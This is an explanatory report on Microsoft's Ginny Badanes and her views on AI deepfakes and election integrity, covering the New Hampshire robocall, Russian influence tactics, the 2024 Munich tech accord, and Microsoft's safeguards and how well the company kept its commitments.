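# Ginny Badanes on AI deepfakes and election integrity

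## Who is Ginny Badanes, and what does she do at Microsoft?

Ginny Badanes is general manager of Tech for Society, the Microsoft program that works on elections, journalism, human rights and community safety. The program grew out of Democracy Forward, which she led in 2024. She spent much of that election year warning campaigns and voters about deceptive uses of AI.

Badanes's views matter largely because she speaks for Microsoft. The company makes generative AI, including the Copilot chatbot and an image generator. It also sells email and cloud services to most US election offices, and it helped write the promises on election deepfakes that a group of technology companies announced in Munich in February 2024. Badanes therefore has inside knowledge of both the tools and their likely targets, but her employer also has a commercial interest in defending its products.

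### Three terms

Generative AI produces text, images, audio or video on request. For example, Microsoft's Bing Image Creator makes a picture from a typed description.

A deepfake is audio, an image or video that someone has made or altered with AI to deceive people by showing a person saying or doing something they did not. Badanes gave an example in *Threats, AI and Influence Operations Around Elections* (2025), from the Australian security podcast KBKast: Russia took a real video of Kamala Harris at a rally and added one fake line, in a copy of her voice, about the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump.

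Dave Leichtman, Microsoft's senior director of global elections, explained in a 2026 podcast episode, Observations' *Tech and Democracy*, why the definition of "deepfake" includes intent. He gave the example of Imran Khan, the Pakistani politician, who sent speeches out of prison in 2024 so that his staff could make artificial recordings of him giving them. Leichtman considers these recordings a good use of the technology because Khan authorized them, and he uses the word "deepfake" only for malicious ones.

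An influence operation is a covert, coordinated effort, often by a state, to shape what the public believes or argues about, whether or not it changes anyone's mind. One of Badanes's examples is a set of accounts that China used in 2024 to attack Republican members of the House. Many influence operations don't involve AI. Deepfakes, too, are often unrelated to states or elections, as when a swindler phones a pensioner using a grandchild's cloned voice.

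### From campaign technology to Tech for Society

Before joining Microsoft in 2014, Badanes was vice-president of political at CMDI, a political technology firm in Washington. According to Aspen Digital's *Ginny Badanes*, she advised presidential and Senate campaigns there on using data and technology in their finance and treasury operations. At Microsoft, she at first did similar work, helping campaigns make better use of technology.

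The 2016 election changed the job. In CIPE's *Finding Unique Avenues to Take Democracy Forward*, a profile from the Center for International Private Enterprise, she recalled being shaken by the allegations of foreign interference on the eve of the vote. Microsoft soon offered her the chance to build a team for protecting democratic institutions, and she took it. (In the 2025 podcast she put the age of the work at about ten years, which is slightly generous unless it includes her earlier work with campaigns.)

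By November 2019, the team was called the Defending Democracy Program, and Badanes was its director of strategic projects. Microsoft blog posts from January 2023 to July 2024 list her as general manager of the program's successor, Democracy Forward, and she still held that title when the KBKast interview came out in April 2025. On September 15, 2026, she signed a post about the midterms as general manager of Tech for Society.

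Microsoft seems to have renamed and widened Democracy Forward rather than closed it. The program's old web address now leads to Microsoft's *Tech for Society*, which describes the same kind of work on elections, news and information literacy. The change happened between April 2025 and September 2026. Aspen Security Forum's *Ginny Badanes* describes her as having "previously led" Democracy Forward.

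Elections are now only part of Badanes's work. Microsoft divides her program, Tech for Society, into four areas: journalism, elections and societal resilience, justice and community safety, and responsible business practices. *Ginny Badanes*, her board member biography at DC Goodwill, also lists support for law enforcement among her duties. In a feature on civic participation, Microsoft (2026) mentions an Elections and Societal Resilience Team, where Lisa Reppell runs the work on information literacy. That team appears to be part of Badanes's program and to do most of Democracy Forward's former election work. Leichtman, who handles global elections, calls it "societal resilience".

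### What the program does

Badanes described the people her team serves as "highly targeted, low resource" groups that are fundamental to democracy. She meant election authorities, campaigns and party committees, and the newsrooms, think tanks and civil society groups around them. Foreign intelligence services target these groups, though many are small offices with little money for security. They can look large because they run a country's elections or employ famous politicians.

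Much of the help is ordinary computer security. When an organization invites her staff in, they review its systems and recommend changes. She told KBKast that sometimes the team just gives people a phone number to reach someone at Microsoft when something goes wrong. The team tries to offer this help free or at low cost, although the law sometimes limits what a company may give a government.

AccountGuard, which Microsoft launched in August 2018, is an example of this free help. A campaign or nonprofit that uses Microsoft's email signs up, and its staff can also enroll their personal Hotmail and Outlook accounts. Attackers often try personal accounts when office ones are well defended, and without enrollment Microsoft can't tell a campaign manager's private inbox from anyone else's. If Microsoft's analysts see a state-backed group targeting any of these accounts, the company alerts the person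 and the organization and tells them what to do next. By late 2019 the service covered 26 countries and had sent more than 900 such warnings. Members also get free hardware security keys, small devices that confirm a login, according to Masterson's *Protecting Elections and Safeguarding Democracy in the Age of AI* (2023).

Corporations in the United States may not make in-kind contributions to federal candidates, so Microsoft asked the Federal Election Commission for an opinion before offering campaigns the package of free services. The commission agreed that the package was not a prohibited contribution so long as Microsoft offered it on a nonpartisan basis.

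A more ambitious project, ElectionGuard, is free, open-source code that makers of voting machines can build into their products. It encrypts each vote and gives the voter a tracking number to check after the election that the ballot was included in the final tally. Nobody was using it when Badanes described it to Congress in 2019. Microsoft tried it in 2020 in Fulton, Wisconsin, a town of about 3,000 people, and in the 2022 midterms in Franklin County, Idaho. The Council of State Governments later took it on as the first project of its Election Technology Initiative. The trials were small, and they addressed trust in the tally rather than fake media.

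The other half of Badanes's job is inside Microsoft. Her team advises the people who run Bing, Copilot and the company's news service, shares its outside contacts with them and sometimes finds them data. She said in 2025 that AI had shaped most of the team's work for the previous two years. Some of that work was helping newsrooms and election offices use the new tools, but more of it, "unfortunately", in her word, was working out how people would misuse them and then designing safeguards with the product teams. Although this internal work is the hardest part of her job for outsiders to check, it is probably where she has the most influence over deepfakes, because product teams, unlike campaign advisers, can change what an image generator will make.

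### Her testimony to Congress in 2019

Badanes was one of four witnesses who testified before a House Homeland Security subcommittee on November 19, 2019, about threats to the 2020 presidential election. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Road to 2020* (2020) contains the transcript, her written statement and her later written answers.

Badanes wrote about campaign security, comparing campaigns to technology startups that need the cybersecurity of a large enterprise. They form quickly, have unpredictable budgets and seldom employ a cybersecurity expert. Microsoft had told nearly 10,000 customers in the previous year that state-backed hackers had targeted or compromised them. Most of the recent activity came from Iran, North Korea and Russia. Her advice to campaigns was basic, starting with password managers and a second login step on every account.

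She wanted Congress to lead on international norms against state attacks on democratic institutions, and she pointed to the Paris Call, a declaration on conduct in cyberspace that governments and companies had been signing since 2018. She also wanted government, industry, academics and campaigns to work on the problem together. Most concretely, she asked for lasting federal money for state and local voting officials, so that they could plan ahead and replace old equipment. She was careful about criticizing the government, though. When the chairman asked whether Washington had failed to put in the resources, the other three witnesses answered yes, while Badanes said, "More could certainly be done."

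Badanes discussed manipulated media in her written statement but not in her oral opening. The statement's section on emerging threats starts with ransomware (software that locks up a victim's files until the victim pays) and its possible use against voter registration databases, followed by one paragraph on deepfakes. She wrote that deepfakes could "damage reputations, fabricate evidence, and undermine trust in our democratic institutions". As responses to the threat, she cited Microsoft's principles for responsible AI and a contest that the company had helped launch with Facebook and the Partnership on AI, an industry consortium, to encourage researchers to build better detectors. None of her requests to Congress concerned deepfakes.

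She returned to deepfakes in her written answers, after the chairman asked about the next frontier of foreign influence operations. She first said that an informed public is among the best defenses, and offered as a model a federal infographic that used the debate over pineapple on pizza to show how foreign operatives inflame an argument. She then described deepfakes as "just one possible avenue" for adversaries in 2020. She had spotted the issue early, but in 2019 it was a side topic for her.

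### Who spoke for Microsoft later

Two of her colleagues presented Microsoft's case on AI and elections to the Senate. Matt Masterson, then Democracy Forward's director of information integrity, wrote the company's statement for a Senate AI Insight Forum on November 8, 2023. The forums were discussions with invited experts, not committee hearings, so the statement was not testimony in the strict sense. Masterson had worked on election security at CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, and another witness at the 2019 hearing had praised that work by name.

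By the time of that statement, AI was the main subject. Masterson warned that people no longer needed a background in Photoshop or a computer science degree to make a deceptive picture of a candidate. The statement called for a common technical standard that would let campaigns mark their genuine media, for AI companies to be open about which images their tools had made, and for candidates to have some form of recourse when others faked their likeness.

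Brad Smith, Microsoft's vice chair and president, testified to the Senate Intelligence Committee on September 18, 2024. Microsoft posted his piece "Securing US elections from nation-state adversaries" the same day. The company's testimony on AI from those two years therefore came from Masterson or Smith. It is unclear whether Badanes has testified again since 2019.

### Microsoft's interest

Leichtman has been unusually direct that this work serves Microsoft's own interests. He told the Observations podcast that something like 95% of the company's revenue comes from democratic countries, and that it does well where the rule of law holds and it can predict regulation. His team says, "Democracy is good for business, so business has to be good for democracy." He sees the self-interest as a strength because work close to the core of the business is more likely to survive.

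The 95% figure is a spoken estimate, and it is weaker evidence than it seems because most rich countries are democracies, so many large American software companies could probably give a similar figure. It does show that Microsoft depends on stable, lawful markets.

Microsoft also has a more specific interest, because many election offices are its customers. Leichtman estimates that roughly three quarters of US election offices use Microsoft for email or cloud services. If an office runs those products carelessly and an attacker gets in, the failure embarrasses both Microsoft and the office. When the interviewer asked whether it was risky for so many offices to share a supplier, Leichtman answered, "Oh, absolutely." But he says the team is separate from sales and marketing and sometimes gives advice that favors no particular company's technology.

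All this explains why Microsoft would protect an election office's email for free, but it doesn't explain the company's approach to generative AI as well. Microsoft earns money when people use its AI tools with few restrictions, and every safeguard against deepfakes also gets in the way of some legitimate customers. Badanes has to argue for those safeguards within Microsoft while also speaking publicly for its products.

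Badanes's societal resilience team has about seven members, by Leichtman's count, and covers media literacy, fraud and scams as well as elections. He is the only one who works solely on elections, which he covers worldwide with the help of a project manager. Badanes told Congress in 2019 that her team was "actually quite small" and got things done by working across the company. The team relies on Microsoft's threat analysts to find foreign operations and on its engineers to change the products, so people who don't report to her do much of what she describes as Microsoft's work on elections.

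## How does she think deepfakes threaten elections, and has the record agreed?

Badanes expected generative AI to cause trouble in the 2024 elections, but said so cautiously. At the Paris Peace Forum in November 2023, she spoke of "a lot of concerns" about what the technology would mean, particularly for information operations. She had just published a report noting that two billion people could vote in national elections over the next 14 months. The stronger claim that AI made the threat more severe than ever came from the interviewer in GZERO Media's *AI & election security*.

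GZERO interviewed her again in 2024, after many of those votes were over. According to GZERO Media's summary, she said deepfake videos and robocalls had not altered any results but had undermined public trust. Her quoted words are again milder. She was glad people were learning that AI could disrupt elections, but said a "downside effect" was that they were "starting to question what they're looking at".

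Looking back on the previous year in a KBKast interview that aired in April 2025, Badanes said people had feared a "big AI apocalypse" in which fake candidates would persuade voters, but "that's not what we saw". As far as Microsoft could tell, nobody had used AI widely or effectively enough to change an election's outcome. She added that this might not last, because the technology was moving quickly and adversaries were finding ways to weaponize it.

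Her position has been consistent, but it is hard to disprove because she gave no date by which a serious disruption should have happened and no measure of what would count as one. She is more precise about the difference between activity and effect. She told KBKast that a state running an influence operation often has no influence at all, and that sometimes it only wants chaos.

She also fears that people will stop believing anything they see online, which would help anyone who wants to dismiss a genuine recording as an AI fake. Researchers call this benefit the liar's dividend. Her worry is plausible, but she offered no measurement of the effect in either interview.

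### Why audio worries her most

Badanes said that most people in her field had expected fake video in 2024, but that Microsoft mostly saw fake audio. She also considers audio the most effective kind of deepfake. A voice is easier to copy than a moving face, there are more recordings to build a model from, and fake audio is hard to detect with software.

Her colleague Clint Watts, who runs the Microsoft Threat Analysis Center, had made a similar case in September 2024, saying that audio is easier to create and has more impact than other media (The Washington Times, 2024). He had also noticed that people on social media are good at spotting fake videos as a group but "tend to get duped" when they are alone. If he is right, deepfakes should work well over the phone, where people usually listen alone. That would help explain why cloned voices work in scams against pensioners. His view doesn't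 independently support Badanes's, though, because both of them rely on Microsoft's threat analysts.

### The New Hampshire robocall

Her best-known audio case is a phone call thousands of voters received two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary on January 23, 2024. A voice that sounded like Joe Biden's told them to save their vote for November. Steven Kramer, a political consultant, had paid a New Orleans magician $150 to make the recording, according to the Associated Press' *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden* (2025). Kramer testified that he wanted to warn people about AI.

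Badanes told KBKast that the person responsible had been caught and, she believed, "has gone to jail for that". She was wrong about jail. Kramer had not yet stood trial when the interview aired, and on June 13, 2025, a jury acquitted him of all 22 charges, according to NHPR's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025). Half of the charges were for voter suppression, a felony, and half were for impersonating a candidate.

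The verdict seems to have turned on election law more than on AI. The Democratic National Committee had refused to sanction the primary, so the defense called it a meaningless straw poll that the voter suppression law did not cover. The defense also argued that Kramer had not impersonated a candidate, because the message never gave Biden's name and Biden had not entered the race. (Biden won anyway, as a write-in, although that doesn't tell us how many people stayed at home because of the call.)

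The civil penalties were heavier. The Federal Communications Commission fined Kramer, who ordered the calls, $6 million in September 2024, and Lingo Telecom, which carried them, agreed to pay $1 million. In November 2025 a federal court entered a default judgment against Kramer in a suit by the League of Women Voters and three individual voters. He owes the three voters $22,500. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that Kramer said he would not pay the judgment or the fine.

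### How a Russian fake reaches the news

Badanes's two main Russian cases are more sophisticated. In the Harris clip, the operators spliced the false line into the rally video so subtly that viewers couldn't detect it without technical analysis. People debunked the clip quickly and it didn't spread widely, but Badanes called it a sign of things to come.

The other case involved the 2024 Paris Olympics rather than an election. Before the Games, Russia released *Olympics Has Fallen*, a fake Netflix-style documentary that attacked the Olympic committee. It opened with an image of Tom Cruise, and an AI copy of his voice narrated the film. Badanes took it as evidence of what Russian operators can do when they want to make something elaborate. She gave no audience figures for it, so both cases are better evidence of skill than of influence.

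Reach depends more on what happens after the operators finish a video, and here Badanes described a sequence that she has seen Russia use repeatedly:

1. Operators post a fake video, usually on Telegram and sometimes on X. It may contain AI, or they may simply have filmed it.
2. Russian state media run a story about the video. Few people outside Russia trust those outlets, so this is not enough.
3. Influencers with some connection to the Russian government or its media post about the story.
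4. People with no such connection see the posts and share them.
5. A more ordinary news site notices the chatter and writes a real article about it.
6. Larger outlets now feel free to report on the story or respond to it.

Many videos fail along the way. When one succeeds, the final article describes what people are saying on social media, and its readers may never learn that the story started with a fake video. AI is used only in the first step, if at all. A better image generator might make the video cheaper or more convincing, but it wouldn't help much with the later steps, which depend on people.

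### Fake newspapers and small races

AI may matter more for text. Badanes described fake local news sites, which take a real town's name and add a word like "Herald" so that outsiders assume the paper exists. The owners mix real articles with invented ones. American political operatives did this long before the current AI tools, and some owners only want the advertising money. She said AI changed the practice in 2024 by letting people build the sites faster, helping foreign writers sound like native speakers, and rewording copied articles so that scanning systems missed them. Iran built such sites that year, though she judged its influence efforts not very effective.

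A later Iranian operation targeted real news outlets instead of creating a fake newspaper. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes how Iranian operatives used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories with small and medium-sized outlets around the world. Some legitimate outlets published them before OpenAI stopped the effort. The operation fits Badanes's account of AI-written news well, though it did not rely on deepfakes.

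She also drew attention to small races. The accounts China used against Republican House members in 2024 seemed to target candidates whose policies Beijing disliked. The operation was small and not very effective, but it was new behavior for China, which has mostly focused on espionage. A fake about a local candidate might also get less scrutiny than one about Kamala Harris. Robert Osazuwa Ness, a Microsoft researcher, has raised this as a gap in the evidence, because national media may never hear of such a case.

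### "Fraud" as the word for it

In late 2024, Badanes, Ness and his colleague Madeleine Daepp discussed how to explain the threat of deepfakes to voters on *Ideas*, a Microsoft Research podcast. Ness and Daepp had spent part of that year studying generative AI in Taiwan and India. Badanes prefers the word "fraud" because people already know they don't want to be defrauded of their money, and she has found that they quickly understand "we do not want voters to be defrauded". The word also separates deception from harmless uses of AI, such as a cartoon.

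Ness had seen something similar in Taiwan. When the two researchers raised AI and elections, people tried to work out which party they supported. Fraud was a much less partisan subject, but he also pointed out that the word suggests a crime, while a deceptive political message may be protected speech. Kramer's case illustrates the problem, since he was acquitted even though a faked presidential voice had told people to skip a primary.

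An account on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, posted AI videos of Taiwanese politicians, labeled as AI. Puma Shen, a Taiwanese legislator, told Ness that some viewers might know a video was fake and still feel that it showed something he would do. Nobody has defrauded those viewers in the usual sense, but the video has hurt him. Badanes's word is probably a good one for robocalls and scams, but it fits this kind of propaganda badly. Her evidence that the word "breaks through" is her own experience with audiences, not a test against other wording.

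### Women in politics

Badanes thinks deepfakes are already doing their worst damage outside election campaigns. She told KBKast that more than 90% of deepfakes on the internet depict women and that almost all of those are pornographic. She gave no source for the figure. She worries that this will harm democracy because women who expect such treatment will decide not to run for office, when it is already hard to recruit them.

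The interviewer asked whether fewer women would now enter politics. "I don't have any data to back that up", Badanes answered. Women in politics had told her they were anxious, and she thought it quite likely that some women would stay out, but she didn't know whether there was a trend.

That is a fair statement of the evidence, and the effect would be difficult to find even if it were large, because counts of election deepfakes don't include women who decide not to run. A sexual deepfake can deter a candidate even if no voter believes it, and the fear of one can deter her before anyone has made it.

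### What researchers counted in 2024

Postiglione, Gortner and colleagues (2026) made the most detailed independent count in *A Nonpartisan Study of Deepfake Activity and Engagement*. They gathered 414 items from an academic database of political deepfakes, from fact-checkers and from news alerts. After removing items that were no longer online, fell outside May to December 2024 or came from unsuitable sources, they had 231 deepfakes about the US presidential election. Of these, 169 were images, 38 were videos and 24 were audio clips.

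These numbers don't fit well with what Badanes said about audio. Almost three quarters of the sample were still images and only about a tenth were audio, even though the researchers counted a video with a soundtrack as both video and audio. She may still be right about what Microsoft saw. The study covered social media, so it would have missed phone calls, and it started more than three months after the New Hampshire robocall. Fact-checkers may also overlook audio, since it is hard to detect. And she was partly talking about which fakes work best, which a count doesn't measure. But "mostly audio" looks wrong as a description of what American voters came across online.

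Of the 231 items, 149 appeared during six days in mid-August, just before the Democratic convention, including 50 on August 18. The researchers found that deepfakes tended to appear three or four days before major campaign events, but the correlation was weak (at most 0.21), and there was no significant rise before the September presidential debate. They judged the pattern to be opportunistic, without the synchronized activity of known disinformation campaigns. This is some evidence that the typical 2024 deepfake was not part of a foreign operation.

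Some of these items reached a lot of people. Views peaked at 79.9 million on July 21, the day Biden withdrew. Deepfakes from the week before a major event averaged about 34,000 likes, compared with about 17,000 at other times. Views and likes don't show whether people believed the deepfakes, and the study did not measure votes. The researchers selected items that depicted political figures, whether or not they had fooled anyone, so the 231 may include obvious jokes.

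Nobody has produced good evidence against Badanes's claim that AI changed no result in 2024. The R Street Institute's *AI and elections*, a policy briefing for 2026, also judged the effects far smaller than people had feared.

### The 2026 midterms

Use of deepfakes grew sharply at the next American election, and much of the growth came from campaigns. In March, Reuters' *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* (2026) described an ad from the Republican Party's Senate campaign committee. In the ad, James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for Senate in Texas, appears to call radicalized white men the country's greatest domestic terrorist threat in a video he never filmed.

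Political scientists tracked such ads through the fall. Ridout and Franz published *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads* (2026) on October 6. Ten days later, Raw Story's *GOP goes wild on deep fake campaign ads* (2026) cited a count of more than 220 ads from the Wesleyan Media Project, which studies campaign advertising. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) reported that spending had risen to $137 million from almost nothing in the previous cycle, and that more than 70% of the videos did not disclose the use of AI. Political Wire's *$137 Million in AI-Generated Ads Flood the Midterms* (2026) quoted a New York Times finding that Republican campaigns and their allies had produced over 80% of the ads, often to show opponents beside polarizing Democrats.

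These figures aren't comparable with the 231 deepfakes from 2024, which were social media posts, not paid ads. They also cover any ad with AI-generated material, even one that only uses an invented background and doesn't fake anyone's speech. Still, Badanes was right that the quiet of 2024 might not last. She anticipated the source less well, at least in her 2025 interview, where she talked mainly about Russia, Iran and China. The midterm ads came from American campaigns and political groups that spent their money openly.

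There is much less evidence about the ads' effects. Less than two weeks before the vote, Dale Leal (2026) reported in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* that their electoral and social impact was still unknown. Two weeks after the vote, Bode and Groome (2026) published researchers' lessons in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections*, but those are mostly about chatbots and election offices.

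The evidence on trust still consists largely of experts' and officials' worries. Walker (2026), in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election*, found that experts fear voters will begin to doubt real footage, and Bode and Groome cite survey data in which election officials share the concern. Badanes has raised it since 2024, and she may well be right, but a survey of officials doesn't establish how much voters' trust has changed, or how much of any change is due to AI.

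### Why 2024 was quieter than expected

Daepp thinks prevention kept the expected deluge of deepfakes from arriving. In her conversation with Badanes and colleagues, she credited "a huge number of people making a very concerted effort". She said candidates had learned what to look for, Microsoft's analysts had tracked and reported foreign operations, and the authorities had acted early. She cited the fines over the Biden robocall and charges against five people in India over a manipulated video. People who worked in the field in India told her they would stay away from that sort of thing.

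Ness replied that prosecution deters people inside a country but does little to deter a foreign state. Badanes accepted this, but argued that US intelligence agencies had helped in another way, by publicly naming foreign operations so that voters knew what to expect. Taiwan is her main example of a public that was ready. All three work for Microsoft, and Daepp was praising Badanes's own team, so they have a stake in this assessment.

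The other explanation is that conventional deception already worked. Badanes told KBKast that most of Russia's 2024 videos contained no AI, because the old tricks still worked and there wasn't really a need for new ones. Watts said that Russian operators had all tried deepfakes and then gone back to small video edits. Even the Indian video in Daepp's example turned out to be a "cheap fake", made without AI. The tools may also have been too weak. OpenAI did not release Sora, its video generator, to the public until December 2024, after the US election.

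For foreign states, the better explanation seems to be that simpler deception works well enough. That would explain why some operators tried deepfakes and gave them up, which fear of prosecution does not. Prevention is a more believable explanation for domestic actors. During the 2024 campaign, Kramer faced a possible sentence of decades in prison, and another consultant could reasonably have taken that as a warning. A jury has since acquitted him, which makes the warning much weaker.

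The midterms offered a rough test of whether federal prevention efforts had been holding back foreign deepfakes, because much of that work had ended by then. Larry Norden of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, told Hendrix (2026), in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*, that election officials had lost federal training, free security services and support for sharing information about threats. If those protections had been working, 2026 should have brought many more foreign deepfakes. The growth that researchers have documented so far is in domestic advertising, which those programs were never meant to stop. A count of foreign deepfakes in the midterms, like the 2024 study, could still find an increase.

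## What did technology companies promise in Munich, and what did Microsoft do?

Twenty technology companies announced the Munich accord on February 16, 2024. Executives from Adobe, Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok presented it at the Munich Security Conference, and twelve other companies, including X, also signed, according to PBS's *Tech giants sign voluntary accord to combat election deepfakes generated with AI* (2024). Seven more joined later. Three of the 27 signatories are Microsoft and two companies it owns, LinkedIn and GitHub.

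### The text of the accord

*A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (Munich Security Conference, 2024) covers realistic audio, video and images made with AI to mislead people about the appearance, voice or actions of candidates, election officials and other key people in an election. It also covers AI-generated media that give voters false information about when, where and how to vote.

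The signatories left out models meant for research or mainly for business customers. Their definition also excludes text, so the accord doesn't apply to AI-written newspapers or to a chatbot that gives the wrong date for an election. The companies acknowledged that "cheapfakes", made without AI, can do the same harm, but they promised nothing specific about them.

They made eight commitments "through 2024":

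1. Develop technology that identifies realistic AI-generated images or certifies where a file came from, and work toward attaching machine-readable information to what users generate.
2. Assess their models to understand how people might use them to make deceptive election content.
3. Try to detect such content on their own platforms.
4. Try to deal appropriately with what they detect, for example by adding context, while protecting satire, art, education and political expression.
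5. Share best practices with one another, and explore ways to share tools and technical signals after an incident.
6. Tell the public how they handle such content, for instance by publishing their policies.
7. Keep consulting civil society groups, academics and other experts around the world.
8. Support public education about the risks.

Most of these are promises to try. The accord is voluntary and has no penalties, reporting schedule or measure of success. Its only deadline is the end of 2024.

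None of the eight commitments requires a company to refuse a request for a fake picture of a candidate. Prevention is one of the accord's seven broader goals, but a company could pursue that goal just by researching "reasonable precautions".

### Badanes's reading of it

Badanes discussed the accord on September 16, 2024, at a conference in Washington. Her remarks are available as rough live captions in the Center for Democracy & Technology's *Future of Speech Online* (2024). She said government officials had been asking her team about election deepfakes for a year and a half or more, even in meetings about other subjects. She thought Microsoft had to respond because it makes AI and invests in another leading AI company.

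Badanes said the accord brought together the companies that make AI tools and the companies that distribute what people make with them, and that both accepted some responsibility. She guessed that many in the audience would consider this the bare minimum. But she didn't think the industry had worked together like this on earlier threats to public information.

The companies agreed on the wording together, then each carried out the eight commitments separately because, Badanes said, their products are so different. She admitted that the result was not "the perfect agreement", and she thought the work on public resilience was probably the most effective part.

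Her explanation is fair but incomplete. Arm, which designs computer processors, can't follow the same rules as TikTok. But Microsoft, Google and OpenAI all offer image generators to the public and could have agreed on a common test for them.

### Training campaigns and taking reports

Much of Microsoft's work under the accord was training. In Microsoft's *Combatting AI deepfakes* (July 2024), Badanes listed trips to Taiwan in February, India in March, several European Union countries in May, and Britain and France in the summer. Her team then went to both US party conventions. Microsoft later reported 150 sessions with 4,700 participants, according to the Brennan Center (2025).

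The sessions covered how a campaign should respond if someone released a deepfake of its candidate. Badanes wanted campaigns to have a plan before that happened, partly because she still thought a fake recording could disrupt a small local race. Attendance figures don't show whether the training worked, and it would be hard to tell because few of these campaigns are likely to have faced a serious deepfake in 2024.

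Microsoft also set up an online form for candidates, campaigns and election officials who suspected that someone had made a deepfake of them. Its staff would analyze the file, send back their findings and act if the file broke the rules on one of Microsoft's own platforms. If the video was on Telegram or X, Microsoft could only give the campaign its opinion on whether the file was fake. In September, Badanes worried that the industry hadn't spread the word well enough, and she doubted that every local candidate knew about the form.

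### Blocking pictures of candidates

Microsoft also blocked its image generator from making pictures of the presidential candidates in 2024. Badanes called this a necessary precaution and said she would like to lift it once Microsoft had the right restrictions in place.

Leichtman described the system on the Observations podcast in 2026. Microsoft gets lists of candidates from election authorities, including Britain's, and keeps updating them. After the filing deadline, staff load the names, and the company's tools stop generating likenesses of those people for the rest of the election. When he spoke, Microsoft hadn't yet loaded any names for that year's British elections, but it planned to load those of candidates for the Scottish and Welsh parliaments.

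The rule is looser outside election periods. Leichtman said there is an argument that people should be able to make satirical videos of public figures such as Keir Starmer, then Britain's prime minister. If Britain called a general election, Microsoft would block Starmer's name too.

This is a sensible compromise, and it goes further than any of the eight commitments, but it has obvious gaps. Someone can make a deepfake before the filing deadline and release it afterwards, or use another company's generator. Leichtman mentioned only candidates, although the accord also covers election officials. The block also stops people from making satirical pictures of candidates when they would most want to.

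### How well the companies kept their promises

The best independent review is the Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025). It uses three sets of company statements: replies to a May 2024 letter from Senator Mark Warner, then chair of the Intelligence Committee; updates for the accord's website that September; and answers to the center's own request in December.

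About 85% of the companies gave Warner some information. Fewer than half sent an update for the website, and only 12 of the 27 answered the Brennan Center. Microsoft was one of six companies that responded all three times. The companies that reported covered about two thirds of the commitments on average.

For each commitment, the reviewers gave a company the best of its three ratings. Microsoft met six of the eight commitments. It partly met the commitment on transparency because it described its policies but gave no figures for content it had removed. It did not meet the commitment to assess its models because it never mentioned evaluating them for this risk. OpenAI met all eight, while NetApp, a data storage company, sent nothing and met none.

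These ratings are based on what companies said about themselves. The Brennan Center's *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) explains that the reviewers assumed good faith and did not check the claims. Microsoft failed on assessing models, and OpenAI would have too if it hadn't described its testing in its December reply.

Microsoft may therefore have failed to report its work on that commitment, rather than failed to do it. Badanes told the September conference that the company had red-teamed Copilot's election answers, meaning testers had deliberately tried to make it go wrong. But those were written answers, which the accord doesn't cover, so her remark doesn't show that anyone had tested the image generator for election deepfakes.

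Microsoft did more labeling than it had promised. The accord excluded business products, but Microsoft told Warner in 2024 that it attached provenance information to images from both its business and consumer tools.

The Brennan Center complained in 2024 that the pledges were "entirely unenforceable", and its later review supports this. Its main proposal for any future accord is that signatories pay into a common fund for independent audits. Without something like that, outsiders can't tell whether a company did little or reported its work badly.

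### After the accord ran out

The companies don't appear to have renewed the accord. In November 2024, the Munich Security Conference organized a discussion in Rio de Janeiro among signatories and officials, and in February 2025 it organized a roundtable on the accord and the future of AI and elections.

By early 2026, campaigns were making deepfakes themselves, including for radio, and no radio broadcaster had signed the accord. The campaign of Brian Shortsleeve, a Republican running for governor of Massachusetts, released a radio ad that used an imitation of Governor Maura Healey's voice to say things she had never said, according to Biometric Update's *Senator presses tech platforms to crack down on deepfakes before midterms* (2026).

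On March 16, Warner wrote to 17 companies, including Microsoft. He called voluntary efforts like the accord "imperfect" but among the few meaningful defenses before the midterms. His letter was not binding either, but it was much more specific than the accord (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner Pushes Tech Companies to Take Action Against Deepfakes, Maliciously Manipulated Media*, 2026). Warner wanted AI companies to put visible watermarks on everything their products generate and to require the same of firms that resell their tools. He also asked them to share detectors with newsrooms and to find and warn people who were being impersonated. Several recipients, such as Midjourney, Canva and Reddit, had never signed the accord.

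Twenty-four civil society groups asked technology companies on June 17 to "commit, or re-commit" to the accord for future elections. In Verified Voting's *A Call to Tech Companies* (2026), they also asked for public reports before and after the November vote, with figures on the election problems each company had found and what it had done about them. They said several platforms had cut back their election programs over the previous year and a half.

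OpenAI and Google granted some of these requests. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) describes invisible watermarks on its images and a public tool for checking them. OpenAI also began answering requests for realistic pictures of election interference with cartoons, which allows more commentary than Microsoft's outright block on candidates. Google's Richardson (2026) promised further limits on misleading election images in *How we’re supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections* and said political advertisers must disclose synthetic content. Neither company mentioned the Munich accord in its post.

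### Why Copilot stopped answering election questions

At the same September 2024 conference, Badanes explained Microsoft's decision about Copilot. Copilot, originally called Bing Chat, combined an OpenAI model with Microsoft's search index. It looked up web pages and summarized them, a method called grounding. Colleagues had shown Badanes research suggesting that grounding would keep false information out of the answers.

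Badanes thought Copilot's answers were now good and said it had earned "pretty good grades" in tests. But she thought even a hypothetical one in ten answers being wrong or slightly misleading would be too many for an election. So when people asked about elections, Copilot told them to run an ordinary search instead. She hoped Microsoft could lift this restriction in a year or two, though she didn't know how long it would take.

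AI Forensics and AlgorithmWatch, two European research groups, found that Copilot incorrectly answered one in three basic questions about candidates, polls, scandals and voting, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Copilot AI Gives Misleading Election Info, New Study Finds*. Microsoft may well have improved the product before Badanes spoke, but the finding still makes her caution look justified.

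Another weakness of grounding is that the answer depends on which pages the search finds. In CyberScoop's *AI is getting better at election facts*, Isabel Linzer of the Center for Democracy & Technology said that campaigns now format their material so that AI models will use it. Members of Congress made a similar complaint in a May 2026 letter to AI companies, published by the Office of Rep. Lawler (2026). They feared that if one side flooded the web with its material, a chatbot would present that material as authoritative.

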